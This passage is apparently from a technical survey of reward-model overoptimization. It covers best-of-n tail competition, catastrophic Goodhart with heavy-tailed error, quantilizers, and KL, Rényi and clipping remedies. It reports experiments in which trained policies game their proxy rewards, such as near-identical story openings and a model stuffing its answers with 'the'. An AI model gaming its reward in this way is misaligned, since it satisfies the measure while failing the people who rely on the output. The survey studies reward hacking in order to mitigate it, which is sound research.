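*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes the rise and fall more concretely for questions with a checkable answer. Best-of-n picks a correct answer only if the best-scoring correct answer scores higher than the best-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct answers be normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers with mean μw and standard deviation σw.

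With two samples, the average matters most. Best-of-2 improves on a single draw if a random correct answer usually outscores a random wrong one, which means μc > μw. With many samples, the spread matters more, because the maximum of n normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). If wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, their maximum starts lower and grows faster. Setting the two maxima equal gives

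n = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

For a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.4, this is exp(3.125), or about 23. Halving the spread gap to 0.2 raises it to about 270,000, so a modest change in a reward model can turn a serious problem into an unnoticeable one.

The formula gives only the approximate scale of the turning point, and accuracy can peak earlier. Suppose half of all answers are correct, with σc = 1, σw = 1.4 and a mean gap of 1. Calculated directly, accuracy rises from 50% to about 67% near n = 8, then falls to 65% at n = 23 and 38% at n = 1,000. The scores in this example are normally distributed, so overoptimization does not require heavy tails. It is enough for the error to vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones, which breaks the independence assumed in the regressional formula.

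Yano and colleagues tested the idea on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, and in 71% they also had the smaller spread, so accuracy should eventually fall in most cases, though perhaps only far beyond any practical n. For four of the reward models, average accuracy over all problems was still rising at n = 8,192. The normal distribution was also a rough approximation. In one set of mathematics answers scored by the reward model RAMO, the wrong answers' scores passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality only about 5% of the time.

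### Newer models and methods

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied a newer kind of reward model, a language model judge that compares two stories and picks the better one. They trained story-writing models with online DPO (direct preference optimization). The policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and training makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other. A coefficient, also written β, keeps the policy near the reference policy, much as a KL penalty does. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

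Overoptimization appeared here too. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a judge that reasoned before answering peaked at 803 Elo points and fell to 501 by step 460, in ratings based on the gold judge's pairwise choices. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on ordinary pairs of stories, but judges that answered immediately produced the better peak policy in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to how well a proxy withstands optimization, though Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that it was a good one.

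The policies that the gold judge rated highest did not obviously write well. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the peak policy began with the same line. A different judge compared the best policies from the two kinds of training and preferred those trained with immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases. Policies can evidently exploit a gold judge's preferences, not only a proxy's.

In these runs, peak gold rating rose as regularization weakened, from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the weakest setting tested. This is compatible with the penalty working like early stopping, because the strongly regularized policies may have stayed on the part of the curve where gold rating was still rising. The recorded KL values were too heavily processed to show whether they did.

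Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, though Raychev and colleagues kept one with a tiny coefficient of 0.00003 when training their reasoning judges. If the early-stopping result of Gao and colleagues holds for current methods, dropping the penalty need not reduce true quality, as long as developers can tell when to stop training. For that, they would need a measure of quality other than the proxy, such as fresh human judgments.

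### Choosing n and penalizing unfamiliar answers

With best-of-n, stopping early means choosing a smaller n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, which would make the right n easy to find. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for that turning point using a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores.

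The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose outputs are correct only if their proxy reward is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n accuracy then rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, drops to 5% near n = 45, and climbs towards 100% after that. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once as proxy reward increases. This assumption is plausible for many reward models, but anyone who tunes n is relying on it.

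Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing a random number of samples, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. When proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this method is nearly as efficient as the exponential tilt, coming within 0.007 nats of the tilt with the same average reward. Like best-of-n, it also limits how much more likely any output can become, in this case to a factor of μ + 1.

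No single n suits every question, because the turning point depends on the scores of the answers to that question. Yano and colleagues therefore fit two normal distributions to the scores as samples arrive, without using labeled answers, and treat the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. They draw at least 32 samples, then stop once the lower-mean distribution has the larger spread and the estimated turning point has passed.

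The rule's main benefit was less sampling. With one 1.7-billion-parameter reward model and a limit of 8,192 samples, it reduced sampling by 28% while overall accuracy stayed at 37.3%. On the problems where overoptimization occurred, accuracy fell from 15.8% at n = 32 to 3.7% without the rule and 7.9% with it. Among the four reward models in the same set of results, the largest improvement in overall accuracy was 0.7 percentage points. The minimum of 32 samples is too high for a problem like the worked example, where accuracy peaks near n = 8.

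Another approach is to lower the scores of unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network's predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. This penalty assumes that when an unfamiliar answer scores highly, part of the score is probably due to the reward model's error. They trained the network only on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and tested the method on those problems, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

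| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Pessimism reduced the fall in accuracy everywhere but did not eliminate it, although Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as improving steadily with n. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so pessimism could not make up for a weak proxy. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one of their examples, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and ignored the required format, and the penalty lowered it to 996th.

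Yu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method from Huang and colleagues, which limits the chi-squared divergence (equivalently, the order-2 Rényi divergence) from the reference policy. Yu and colleagues report that the earlier method kept accuracy from falling as n grew, but for most models had difficulty beating ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

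## Catastrophic Goodhart: when the error is heavy-tailed

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, overoptimization began only after a policy reached a substantial KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a substantial divergence is not always necessary. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

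A reward U is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds u shrinks more slowly than any exponential as u grows, meaning that exp(au) × P(U > u) grows without limit for every a > 0. A tail that shrinks like u⁻³ is heavy, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

### A large reward for almost no divergence

The proof moves a little probability onto extreme outputs. Choose a constant c and a high threshold t. Scale up the outputs scoring above t until their total probability is c/t, and scale down all the others to compensate. The boosted outputs score more than t, so they add at least c to the average reward. Their contribution to the KL divergence is at most

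(c/t) × log(1/P₀(U > t)),

where P₀ is the probability under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises. The gain remains at least c, and c can be any number.

For example, let P₀(U > u) = u⁻³ for every u above 1. The mean reward is then 1.5, and outputs with reward above a threshold t have a mean reward of 1.5t.

| Change to the reference policy | New mean reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 | Density ratio of the boosted outputs |
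|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put 1% of the probability above 1,000 | 16.5 | 0.15 nats | 11.5 nats | 10 million |
| Put 0.01% above 1,000,000 | 151.5 | 0.003 nats | 23.0 nats | 100 trillion |

The second policy has nine times the reward at about a fiftieth of the KL divergence, but its density ratios and Rényi divergence are much larger. To make the first change, a quantilizer would need q to be at most one in ten million, and best-of-n would need about ten million samples. With the exponential tail exp(−u), the first change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats and the second about 100.

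A stronger KL penalty does not help, because the reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence vanishes. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum for any β, and the exponential tilt does not exist. The result also applies to language models, because a model can reproduce any reweighting of whole answers through its token probabilities. A model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its rewards have a maximum, but Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy-tailed curve up to sufficiently large values.

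### What happens to true utility

A small KL divergence does limit how much the average of a light-tailed quantity can rise. If true utility V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the first policy in the table can raise its average by at most 0.55 and the second by at most 0.08, according to the square-root bound from Aouad and colleagues. This is catastrophic Goodhart, in which proxy reward grows without limit while true utility ends up no higher than under the reference policy. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimization achieves nothing, which may be harmless in itself. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the tail of the error is critical, and distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where overoptimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

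Outcomes can be much worse if harm is itself heavy-tailed. Applying the theorem to a cost instead of a reward shows that some policies have an arbitrarily high expected cost at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, however heavy the tail is.

### Light-tailed, independent error

The picture is much better when V and the error X are independent and have light enough tails. The tilt's weight then splits into two factors,

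exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β),

so the tilt acts on V exactly as if developers were optimizing V directly with the same β. The error uses up some of the KL divergence but does not reduce V. For a normal V with standard deviation σ, average true utility rises by σ²/β.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that if V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β goes to zero. They state this for all light tails, but it requires tails lighter than every exponential. For example, if X has the tail exp(−x) and V is standard normal, the tilt exists only for β above 1. The gain in true utility V is 1/β, so it stays below 1, while the average error X grows without limit as β approaches 1.

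### Quantilizing with a heavy-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that keeps only outputs with U above a threshold t, which is a quantilizer with q = P₀(U > t). Its success depends on how much an extra unit of true utility raises an output's chance of passing the threshold. The table compares outputs with V = 1 and V = 0 when the error is independent of V.

| Error | How much likelier the better output is to pass | Average true utility as q goes to 0 |
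|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | About 15,000 times at t = 10, and more at higher thresholds | Rises towards the highest possible value |
| Exponential, tail exp(−x) | 2.7 times at every threshold | Levels off above the reference level |
| Power law, tail x⁻³ | 1.37 times at t = 10, 1.003 times at t = 1,000 | Returns to the reference level |

With a power-law error, nearly every output that passes a very high threshold does so because of its error rather than its true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove the last row for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors when V has a sufficiently lighter tail. They prove the first row for errors whose tails shrink faster than any exponential. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove all three outcomes for bounded V.

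Capping the density ratio therefore does not make extreme selection useful. If V is standard normal and the independent error has the tail x⁻³, a quantilizer's gain in true utility falls from about 1.28 at q = 0.1 to about 0.75 at q = 0.01, 0.3 at q = 0.001 and 0.03 at q = 0.000001. At the smallest q, the guarantee allows expected harm to increase by as much as a millionfold, even though the gain is close to zero.

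Best-of-n behaves similarly. Kwa and colleagues simulated it for n up to 65,536, drawing V and X independently from several distributions. With a normal error, V kept rising as n grew. With log-normal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, V peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases and at a much larger n in the sixth. With the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, V never rose much above zero.

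A heavy tail may cause no visible problem until n is very large. Gui, Shao and colleagues simulated Student-t errors, which have heavier tails when they have fewer degrees of freedom. For every value tested from 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true utility had begun to fall by n = 512. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at that point, although in theory it must eventually return to the reference level.

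### How heavy the tails of real reward models are

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores on the generated text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but nobody would use a random token generator as a reference policy.

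Samples of this size cannot show the extreme tail directly. With the u⁻³ tail from the earlier example, the highest of 16,000 rewards would typically be about 30, far below the thresholds in the proof. Kwa and colleagues therefore also used a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

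This search found no sign of the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that the theorem requires. It covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10^2000 sequences, so such rewards could still exist. A light-tailed reward also does not imply a light-tailed error, because heavy-tailed errors and utilities could in principle cancel, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

Later work has tested more reward models, but mostly for whether high-scoring answers are correct. Gui, Shao and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. The spread of the top scores predicted where a smaller n would help no better than chance, but the correctness of the top-scoring answers predicted it well.

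These tests do not reach the extreme tail either. Errors confined to the top millionth of outputs can change a reward model's best-of-32 accuracy by at most 0.0032 percentage points.

### Why light-tailed reward models still overoptimize

True utility can keep rising when errors are light-tailed and independent of it. If these reward models have light-tailed errors, something other than heavy tails must explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because error and utility are dependent, since optimizing for large errors may favor features of an answer that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues also mention that the reward models in the earlier experiments could have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

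Dependence can defeat the guarantee even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true utility. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from outputs with V between −1 and 1, so average true utility cannot keep growing. (Its limit is 1, rather than the 0 given in the paper, because selection still favors the best outputs within that range.)

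True utility can also fall below its starting point, as in the race between right and wrong answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove more generally that if the error is normal but its variance depends on V, extreme selection leads to the value of V where the variance is largest. In one simulated case, true utility declined even though the proxy ranked outputs correctly about 83% of the time.

The shape of the tail may be a poor predictor of whether best-of-n selection helps. Best-of-32 selection with the reward model Starling-7B lowered accuracy on the coding task by 16.5 percentage points compared with a single draw, although Kwa and colleagues had found approximately normal scores for a Starling model of the same size. Conversely, Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-n can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if correct answers have the heavier tail.

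*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out two cases without assuming that utility and error are independent. If they are jointly normal and utility has the larger variance, average utility keeps rising with the proxy reward, whatever their correlation. In the other case, utility is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and the largest errors tend to occur where utility is low. With an error tail of x⁻³, keeping only outcomes with proxy rewards above 100 reduces average utility to about one millionth. A lighter tail is not always safer, since a lighter power-law tail makes utility fall even faster in this construction.

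### Whether training would find these policies

The main theorem proves that bad low-KL policies exist, but not that reinforcement learning will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalized training is more likely to increase both KL divergence and proxy reward, which may let true utility grow too. Training also relies on outputs that the policy produces, and a one-in-a-billion output will rarely appear among them. If one did, its enormous reward would be easy to notice.

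This protection is weaker when training can reach high rewards gradually. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. A separate reward model provided the true utility, and the training software adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual, then filled its answers with the word as the proxy reward passed one billion. Since every extra "the" could increase the reward, training could raise it step by step without first finding a single answer with an extreme reward. Kwa and colleagues say that the result depended on the training settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

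Kwa and colleagues are also more worried about training with a fixed KL target than with a fixed penalty. Under a fixed target, a policy that already exploits the proxy can increase its reward by making the exploit more severe. It can free up KL budget for this by giving up ordinary quality, which adds little to an already enormous proxy reward. They therefore expect true utility to fall back to about the reference level, though they argue this informally rather than prove it.

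### Bounded rewards

The most direct remedy is to bound or clip the reward. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy can gain at most 0.55 in expected reward. In the u⁻³ example, putting 1% of the probability on rewards above 1,000 gains 15, but less than 0.1 if rewards are clipped at 10. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* provides some evidence from 2025 experiments with PPO, in which a lower reward ceiling reduced reward hacking. Increasing the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering proxy reward while improving the win rate.

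Clipping the reward discards useful information when real successes are also rare and enormous. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if both received the minimum reward. Clipping also does not remove the dependence between error and utility. Best-of-n and quantilizers gain little from such changes to the reward because they use only the ranking of outputs. An increasing transformation preserves that ranking, and clipping changes it only by creating ties at the limit.

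### Caps and Rényi penalties

A cap on density ratios prevents the change used in the proof and leaves the reward unaltered, but it also limits how much more likely rare, excellent outputs can become. A Rényi penalty is less strict. With the u⁻³ tail, any order above 1.5 limits the mean proxy reward. At order 2, a policy within 0.15 nats of the reference has a mean proxy reward of at most about 1.85, compared with 16.5 for the first policy in the earlier table.

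Zhang and colleagues prove a general bound on the gain in average proxy reward when the reward's tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(u/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, where K sets the scale. This condition allows heavy tails when θ is below 1. Under a fixed Rényi limit, the gain must be finite. For best-of-n, it grows at most on the order of (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = ½, increasing n from a thousand to a million multiplies that expression by four. The theorem doesn't cover power laws. With a u⁻³ tail, the same increase in n multiplies the average reward by about ten.

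These bounds only limit how much the proxy reward can increase. They do not guarantee that true utility will rise, or even stay at the reference level.

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, against a proxy reward model with half a billion parameters. A stronger reward model supplied the gold reward. To make the proxy heavy-tailed, they raised the absolute value of each proxy reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. They compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, always with a coefficient of 1. Under the KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Under the Rényi penalties, it typically rose and leveled off.

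A second experiment trained a policy to exploit a reward model with token sequences that did not have to make sense as text. Gold reward again rose and then fell under a KL penalty, but it approached a plateau under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. The Rényi penalties may have done better partly because they are stronger, since at the same coefficient a Rényi penalty of either order is at least as large as a KL penalty. A fairer comparison would tune each coefficient separately.

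In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) instead adjust the selection rule for each prompt. Their method estimates the shape of the reward distribution from the sampled answers, then chooses a rule between the exponential tilt and a more cautious one whose weights rise only linearly with reward. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, they use "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score near the top of a bounded scale, so these results do not test protection against rare, enormous rewards.
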